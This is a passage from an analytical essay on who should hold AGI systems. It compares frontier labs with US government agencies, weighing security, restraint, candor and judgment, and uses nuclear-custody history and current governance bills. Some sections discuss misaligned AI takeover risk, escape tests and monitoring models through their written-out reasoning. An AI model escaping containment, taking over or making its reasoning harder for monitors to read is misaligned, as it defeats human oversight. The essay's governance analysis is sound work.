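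The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, giving the United States time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But bureaucracy might slow the project. China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

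It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. With no competing projects, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And since there is only one president, a single project would get more of the government's attention than any one of several would, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

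The government could limit this with rules that let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and that ban the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. A monopoly could get the rules changed, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. They have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

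Centralizing AGI development in one project could strengthen or weaken information security. One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably the government's strongest protections. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. It might also have more potential insiders. In the paper's example, three labs with 100 employees each merge, and the government then expands the project to 1,000 people to beat China, which raises the number of potential insiders from 300 to 1,000. The paper concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. Because China is capable and highly motivated, centralizing might do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China.

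Hadshar and Davidson's strongest claim is that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, partly because they judge the other effects to be small or uncertain. They think the government could protect several projects well enough, that regulation could reduce racing in the West, and that China would respond in ways that cancel much of the benefit. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about each of these. For example, the case against centralizing would be much weaker if only a single project could be made secure enough to keep out a hostile state.

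### If AI takeover is the greater danger

A reader commenting online on Hadshar and Davidson's note, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that its conclusion depends on a low chance of AI takeover. Humans can misuse concentrated power only if they remain in control. Hadshar and Davidson had put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people do, and said they had not modeled the trade-off.

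Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 4 to 8 percent. If the chance of takeover is otherwise 10 percent, a single project lowers it by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of dictatorship by 4. If the chance of takeover is otherwise 40 percent, the project lowers it by 8 points, and the increase in the chance of dictatorship is still 4. The break-even point is a 20 percent chance of takeover for someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad, and 10 percent for someone who considers takeover twice as bad.

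The paper answered that a higher chance of takeover would not settle the matter. If a single project intensified the race with China, it might raise the chance of takeover instead of cutting it. The paper added that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Another reader, Aaron Scher, argued for fewer projects by comparing AGI development to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs. Each project makes its own draws, and Scher thinks one bad draw does more harm than a good one can repair, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If each project carried an independent 5 percent risk of a bad draw, six projects would carry about a 26 percent risk of at least one.

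The reply was that one good project might also make the others safer. A single responsible lab could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone became more careful. Scher doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors. The author defending several projects conceded that the balance could shift toward Scher's view once AI could design world-ending weapons, and later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

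The takeover argument is a serious challenge to the verdict against a single project, because someone can accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still favor a single project. But it only supports having fewer projects, and a lab with a monopoly would meet that aim as well as an agency would. It also assumes that a single project would be careful. One commenter expected President Trump to appoint a leader who would neither understand nor care about the dangers, which would defeat the purpose of having a single project.

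### Could one side still win outright?

None of these methods produces a verdict that holds for everyone. That could change if one side turned out to have no advantage on any of the four. The labs' leads on restraint, candor and judgment are slight enough that the two sides may really be level on them. If so, the agencies would be the better custodians overall, because they are better at preventing theft.

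Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the labs' apparent lead on restraint is a mistake, and the same chance for candor. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance of both is 16 percent. If a single error could cause both, the chance of both could be as high as 40 percent. Giving Anthropic too much credit would be such an error, since its conduct is the main evidence for the labs on both qualities. To come out ahead overall, the agencies would also have to match the labs at containing an AGI, which nobody has seen an agency try.

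The labs could instead come to dominate if they learned to stop state hackers and kept their other leads. That looks some way off, because the two best-known labs are still at or below RAND's third security level. The finding that neither side dominates applies to late 2026, and better evidence or better security could overturn it.

A verdict would also be possible if one quality mattered enough to decide the question alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher James Griffin calls the extreme version of this "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another.

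People who agree that one quality should decide the verdict may still disagree about which one. There is a good case for security, because if a foreign state steals the weights, the public also depends on that state's restraint and judgment, however good the custodian's are. There is also a case for restraint, because a dictatorship backed by AGI might be permanent, and for candor, because overseers who know the truth have a chance to correct the other failings.

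Trumping would also have strange results. If security trumped restraint, a custodian scoring 8.1 on security and 0 on restraint would beat one scoring 8 on security and 10 on restraint. More plausibly, security comes first up to a point, such as the ability to stop a determined state, and further gains matter less than the other qualities. A floor works roughly this way, and in the worked example a floor on security alone would eliminate the lab. Someone who accepts only that floor would choose the agency, but adding a floor on restraint would eliminate the agency too and leave no verdict.

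### Choosing without a winner

Somebody has to hold an AGI once it exists. If the government does nothing, the lab that built it keeps it, so declining to choose a custodian favors the labs.

A justified choice doesn't always require a best option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimization, which means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximization, which only means choosing an option that no alternative beats. When neither the agency nor the lab is better overall, maximization permits either. Another approach, satisficing, accepts an option that is good enough. This is a demanding test for AGI, because both custodians might fail it.

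A government could also break the deadlock by considering factors outside the four qualities, such as how hard the decision would be to reverse. Moving from supervised labs to a single national project is probably easier than moving back, because it is unclear what could restrain such a project once it was powerful. That favors waiting, but the theft of a model's weights is also irreversible, so the argument is weaker if a theft from a lab is likely in the meantime.

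If a government may choose either option, it can end up worse off by choosing more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this could happen to a person who switches between careers in a series of individually reasonable steps. A government could similarly move AGI from a lab to an agency because neither is better, and later from the agency to a second lab for the same reason, even though the second lab is slightly worse than the first. Each move looks acceptable, but together they leave the government with a worse custodian and expose the weights to extra risk.

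The philosopher John Broome answers that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over any worse version of the other. A government that chose the agency over the first lab has therefore already chosen it over the second. It can still change its mind, but only by disowning its original decision. In practice, officials could avoid the problem by comparing a proposed custodian with all the earlier ones as well as the current one.

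### An unknown ranking, or no ranking at all?

We may lack a verdict because nobody yet knows which custodian is better, or because there is no fact about which is better, in which case even complete information would leave the question open.

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that many difficult choices are of the second kind, where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Her dessert example is meant to rule out ignorance as the source of the difficulty. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may find that even the improved pie is no tastier. In that case, neither original dessert was better, and they weren't equal. The person isn't missing any information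 either, because nobody else is a better judge of how the desserts taste to them.

Chang says that such options are "on a par". *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) describes parity as a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang doubts that anyone can be justified in choosing between things that can't be compared at all. But options on a par can be compared, and Chang thinks it is roughly right that a person may rationally choose either.

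The same test works on the invented scores. Wlodek Rabinowicz, another philosopher, defines two things as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Suppose that any weight on security from 20 to 50 percent is reasonable. The lab scores higher at 20 percent, and the agency scores higher at 50 percent. Raising the agency's candor score from 3 to 4 lowers the weight at which it overtakes the lab from 33 percent to about 29 percent. The lab still scores higher at 20 percent, so, as with the whipped cream, the improvement does not settle the ranking.

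This arithmetic does not prove that the custodians are on a par. If one weight between 20 and 50 percent is correct, then one custodian is better and people don't know which. Broome offers another explanation, that "better" is vague, like "bald". On this view, it can be neither true nor false that one option is better, and no fourth relation is needed to explain such borderline cases.

A government's next step should depend on whether the ranking of the custodians is unknown or they are on a par. If the ranking is unknown, the government should pay for staged thefts, escape tests and audits, and be cautious until the results are in. If the custodians are on a par, more tests will not find a winner. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, describes hard choices as "hard because there is no best option" and rejects the habit of treating every one as a puzzle with a hidden answer and then taking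 the least risky option.

That advice suits a choice between careers better than one between custodians of AGI. Much is still unknown about the custodians, including whether either could contain the system. Chang also accepts that people need more confidence when the stakes are higher. Someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights can go on to work, but should go back and check if the worry is that they left a baby in a hot car. By the same standard, it is too early to declare the lab and the agency on a par. Knowing more would remove much of the current uncertainty, though some disagreement about values would probably remain.

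### Labs and agencies differ among themselves

Comparing "the agencies" with "the labs" also hides large differences within each group. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over surveillance, while someone at xAI told the company's chatbot to ignore criticism of the company's owner. The NSA's classified networks are very different from the FBI's jobs site.

Suppose three labs score 3, 6 and 9 on restraint, and three agencies score 2, 4 and 6. The labs average 6 and the agencies average 4, but two of the three agencies are more restrained than the worst lab, and the best agency ties with the middle lab. A government that chose a lab because of the averages could easily end up with one less restrained than a well-chosen agency.

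Averages are especially misleading about theft when several labs have similar models, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. In Scher's example, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single central project. Against three separate labs, the attacker has to divide the effort and has only a 33 percent chance at each, but about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are made up, and the 70 percent assumes that the three attempts are independent. Hadshar and Davidson replied that security only has to be good enough. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to RAND's fourth security level, and perhaps its fifth.

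The weakest lab can matter most for restraint as well. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. For candor, the frankest lab may matter most, since it can warn the public about a danger that all the labs' models share. The labs therefore can't be averaged in the same way for every quality.

Hadshar and Davidson similarly think that the difference between having one AGI project and having several is much smaller than the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement. A central project could give unchecked power to a few people close to the president, or it could be accountable and let many companies sell its technology. Several projects could operate under rules that prevent disasters or under rules that merely waste safety researchers' time. The better version of each arrangement is easy to identify, even though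 it is hard to say whether one project or several is better in general.

They add that the good versions probably go together, because both depend on the government doing its job well. A government that couldn't run one project responsibly might not regulate several responsibly either.

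## Could custody be divided so that each side supplies what it does best?

If neither agencies nor labs are better on every quality, the government doesn't have to give either the whole job. Agencies could help guard the weights, for example, while labs ran the models and outsiders checked both. Custody is already partly divided in the United States, where the labs hold the weights and security officials have a say over releases.

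A division like this works only if one organization can supply a quality that another lacks. One test is whether the quality would remain after the supplier left. A lab would keep a separate network that an agency had built for it, but an agency that relied on a lab's scruples would lose them when the lab stopped working for it.

### Which qualities one side can lend

Security is the easiest quality for one side to supply to the other, and the US government has long supplied it to defense contractors. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, officials write the rules for roughly 10,000 companies that work with classified information. They also inspect the companies' buildings and vet their employees. Officials could do the same for the labs and warn them about particular spies. RAND and Belfield both think the labs may need such help to defend themselves against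 a state.

Contractors lose secrets despite this help. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal data about military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. An agency may also withhold a warning about a planned theft to avoid revealing how it found out.

Each side can lend the other only part of its judgment. A lab can tell an agency what its next model will probably be able to do, and the agency can tell the lab who might misuse it. But whoever makes the decision can ignore the advice, as US intelligence largely ignored its own prediction market.

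A rule that both sides must approve a release would make the advice harder to ignore. Suppose the lab and the agency would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 4 percent of the time. But the rule would also block more safe models. If each side wrongly rejects a safe model 20 percent of the time, again independently, together they will block 36 percent of safe models.

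Restraint is much harder to transfer. Anthropic in effect tried to extend its own restraint to the Pentagon through a contract, and the Pentagon found another supplier. A lab can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights may be able to undo that training. The public's best substitute for a custodian's restraint is a court, a legislature or a second organization with the power to stop the custodian.

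One side can't supply candor for the other either, but the rules that compel it can be copied. Agencies have a legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, and Congress could impose a similar duty on the labs. An agency could give evaluators with security clearances the same terms of access that Anthropic gave METR. Overseers would then depend less on a custodian's honesty, though neither change would make the custodian more honest.

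### Two copies or two keys

How the two sides divide the system itself also matters. If a lab and an agency each hold a complete copy of the weights, a thief can steal either one. If the annual chance of theft is 10 percent at the lab and 4 percent at the agency, the chance of losing at least one copy is 13.6 percent, which is worse than leaving the weights with the lab alone. If the two instead share one encrypted copy and each hold half of the key, a thief has to rob both, and the chance falls to 0.4 percent. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent.

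Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever operates the data center might copy them during that process unless the hardware prevents it. Either side could also stop the system by withholding its half of the key. That would help if the other side were abusing the system, but it could be disastrous if someone urgently needed it to fend off an attack.

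### Secrecy against oversight

Even when someone can supply each of the four qualities, they can conflict with one another. The worst conflict is over secrecy, because overseers and outside experts need some of the information that secrecy keeps from spies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first developer of AGI to hide it for months by default while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Outside scientists could not correct the group's mistakes, and the public could not object to how it used its power.

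Kokotajlo once worried that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. The 2025 essay argues that they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out even if the American public does not. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from the American public. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman did not know of it until after President Roosevelt died.

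The security case for secrecy is that information helps rivals even if they never get the weights. If news got out that a lab had AGI, every foreign intelligence service would know where to send its best people. A hint about which research approach worked could save a competitor months of failed experiments. An announcement could also provoke a government that thought it was about to lose the race into sabotaging the winner's data centers.

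Kokotajlo's point about rivals depends on how secure the custodian is. With the leading labs at or below RAND's third security level, secrecy might hide an AGI from Congress but not from Beijing, which is the worst combination. A custodian that reached the fifth level could hide it from a rival too. But the point about oversight would still hold, because better security would not make a few dozen people less likely to make mistakes.

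The conflict is less severe for some kinds of information than for others:

| Information | Why outsiders need it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They rarely do, since they can test the model on the custodian's machines | The thief has the model |
| Training methods | To judge whether some safety claims are true | A rival saves time but still has to train a model |
| Abilities and test results | To prepare defenses and decide whether to allow a release | Rivals learn what is possible |
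| Accidents and failures | To help victims and notice patterns | Usually embarrassment, sometimes a clue for attackers |

The US government drew a similar line in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report days after bombing Hiroshima. This official account explained the physics and the organization of the bomb project but left out how to build the weapon. The Soviet Union soon printed a Russian translation, so even a carefully edited account may help a rival.

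Training methods are the hardest case. Developers now monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. To judge whether a new design makes that reasoning less readable, an outside expert has to know something about the design, which may be one of the lab's most valuable secrets.

### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

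OpenAI said its inquiry had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later it repeated that they had violated clear policies, CBS News reported. It also called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons for the firings or link them to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

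In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers say they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept managers informed.

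Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. The letter says Wang reported this within minutes. Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had cited, only verbally, the way Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, as Forlini reports.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the letter is the researchers' own account. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has good reason to control what information leaves the company, because every outside partner gives thieves another possible way in. At Anthropic, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos.

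But unclear rules are bad for candor whoever is right, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will say less. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Clear rules would also help security, since a spy can hide more easily among colleagues who all share information informally. OpenAI could still decide what went through an official channel, so evaluators would also need the right to see records themselves.

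### Nuclear weapons after 1946

The United States has divided custody of a dangerous technology before. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. The act gave the bombs, the material for making them and the factories to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces would use the bombs in a war but could not take custody of them unless the president ordered it.

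In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the atomic stockpile from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. The military argued that the people who would use the bombs needed to know how to maintain them, and that a transfer during a surprise attack might take too long. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, saw custody as a question of civilian control and thought the Commission's scientists could look after the weapons better. Truman refused, telling Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

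The division then gave way in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman lets the military hold some bombs without their nuclear cores |
| 1951 | Truman gives the Air Force nine cores during the Korean War |
| From 1953 | Eisenhower transfers many more |
| Late 1950s | New weapons have the core sealed inside, and the military comes to hold most of the stockpile |
| 1967 | Johnson transfers the last finished weapons |

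Civilians thus had exclusive custody of the cores for a little over four years, and they lost their remaining custody after twenty. Congress never had to vote to end it, because the 1946 act let the president transfer weapons by order. War greatly strengthened the military's argument about readiness. Technology removed the remaining barrier, because a civilian custodian could keep a removable core in a separate vault but could not do so once the core was sealed inside the weapon.

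Other parts of the division lasted. Civilians still run the design and production of American nuclear weapons, now under the Department of Energy. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe, after visiting members of Congress found weak American control over bombs assigned to allied forces. The laboratories had their own staff and budgets, and a lock keeps working after the military has the weapon, advantages that civilian custody lacked.

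The precedent suggests that divided custody is fragile when one official can end it and the user has a good reason to want the whole system. An agency would have much the same arguments for holding AGI weights as Forrestal had for holding bombs, since it would want to know the system well and not have to wait for a lab's permission in a crisis. The weights could also be handed over much faster than a stockpile, because they can be copied. The precedent doesn't show that ending the division leads to disaster, since no American commander has used a nuclear weapon without authorization since the bombs were transferred.

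Civilian control did not guarantee candor either. In 1951 the Commission distributed handbills telling people near its Nevada test site that the tests would pose no danger outside the range. In 1990 Congress agreed to compensate people who had developed certain cancers after living downwind.

The Commission also did not always protect the outside advisers whose judgment it had sought. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Commission revoked his security clearance, citing past Communist associations and defects of character. The charges against him had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed. Vetting is one of the most useful services an agency can provide to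 a lab, but it also gives officials a way to get rid of advisers they disagree with.

### Four current designs

Recent proposals divide the work in different ways, and each has a gap:

| Design | What the government supplies | What others supply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project with safety features | Security and control | Judgment, from technical experts | Restraint |
| Open global investment | Help against spies, power to block products | Judgment from the company, restraint from many owners | Candor |
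| Allied partnership | Security, and restraint through several governments | Technical skill from companies | Candor |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Inspection and a check on judgment | Daily custody by the labs | Restraint by the government |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make a government-run AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should take over AGI development. The most important is a board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to approve or forbid new training runs and wider permissions for a model. The others include rules for pausing work, a risk team separate from the people managing the risks, and plans for emergencies such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

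Hastings-Woodhouse also tries to build candor into the project. Technical staff would report every quarter, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a stand-in, using a dissent channel that had to resolve the complaint.

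These channels would help the project's leaders learn the truth, an area where both agencies and labs are weak. But the reports on dangerous abilities would go to the board, selected officials and internal watchdogs, so the public would still rely on what the government chose to release. The safeguards for restraint are weaker still, because a board that can forbid a training run may be unable to stop a president from using an existing system against domestic opponents.

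Bostrom would leave AGI with one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government could block unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models and insist on vetting technical staff. It would also use laws, treaties and perhaps data centers spread across several countries to limit its own ability to seize the companies. Wide ownership is meant to give powerful people everywhere a financial reason to defend the companies' independence, and to reduce rival states' incentive to race by giving them a share of the profits.

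Under this design, the government supplies some of the security, and the large number of owners is meant to supply restraint. But small shareholders may have little say if founders hold shares with 1,000 votes each, as one version allows. Candor depends mostly on company law and regulation. Shareholders hear about risks that could affect the share price, but they may not hear about abuses that would raise it. Spreading data centers across countries would also give thieves more targets. Bostrom accepts spreading them only as far as security permits, and argues that the model is practical because it is already close to how the industry works.

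Belfield proposes an allied partnership in which the United States, friendly governments and companies would train the most advanced models together at heavily guarded sites. Members that followed the rules would get access to scarce AI chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

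Governments would supply the guards and companies the engineers, and each government would have some power to stop the others from misusing the system. That check is uncertain, because allies may help one another with surveillance instead of preventing it. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that Britain's electronic spy agency had received communications from the NSA in a way that broke human rights law until December 2014, because the public had known too little about the safeguards. More partners also mean more insiders who could betray the project, as Klaus Fuchs did when he came to Los Alamos with the British mission and spied for the Soviet Union. The basic arrangement also does nothing to make the partners honest with their own publics, especially after the partnership has absorbed every rival that might expose it.

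The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the four to becoming law, though it was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's evaluator could also limit how fast a lab's models improved and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

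This is the most direct remedy for poor candor at a lab, because the evaluators would see the tests for themselves. It would also cover models that a lab kept for its own use. The competing MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organizations instead. These organizations would have fewer ties to the government, but labs might look for a lenient one unless the law prevented it.

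The bill still leaves the weights with labs, where a capable state could probably steal them. Its duties fall on developers, so it does little to stop an agency from using AGI against the public. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the evaluator that would enforce them has so far been small and weak. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states pass stronger laws. Those laws would help if the federal evaluator became too close to the labs.

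### When partners stop checking each other

A partnership between a lab and an agency can combine their weaknesses instead of their strengths. The lab might bring poor defenses against foreign states, which would make the system easy to steal, and the agency might use its power to classify mistakes, which would make it hard for the public to find out what went wrong.

Partners can also lose the ability to check each other. From 1945 to 1975, in an operation called SHAMROCK, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. According to the Church Committee, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month near the end. The program depended on the companies' cooperation, so they could have been an effective check on it. In 2001 the phone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA customers' records without legal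 authority, while other companies cooperated with the government's surveillance. Congress later gave companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits. A lab that depends on the government for its security, contracts and permission to release models would find it harder to refuse.

A regulator can come to depend on the company it oversees, too. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. By then two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Evaluators inside an AI lab could face the same problem if they relied on the lab's engineers to interpret the test results.

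This dependence weakens joint approval. In the earlier calculation, the chance of approving a dangerous model fell from 20 to 4 percent only because the lab and the agency made independent mistakes. If the agency adopts the lab's verdict half the time, the chance is 12 percent. If it always does, the second approval adds no protection and the chance is 20 percent again.

Ties between the labs and the intelligence agencies are already growing. The task force overseeing the White House accord is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies are also customers of the labs. In December it gave the six companies that signed the accord until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each auditor will therefore work for the company it audits. Dates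 for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The objection is strongest against arrangements that give one agency several jobs. The NSA could inspect a lab's defenses without using the lab's models, and a different body could decide which models the lab may release. Evaluators could rotate between labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors to keep them from growing too close to a plant. Congress could pay for its own evaluators so it would not have to rely on the president's. Separating the jobs would be slower and more expensive than a close partnership, and in a crisis the president would be under pressure to merge them, as Truman and Eisenhower were with the bomb.
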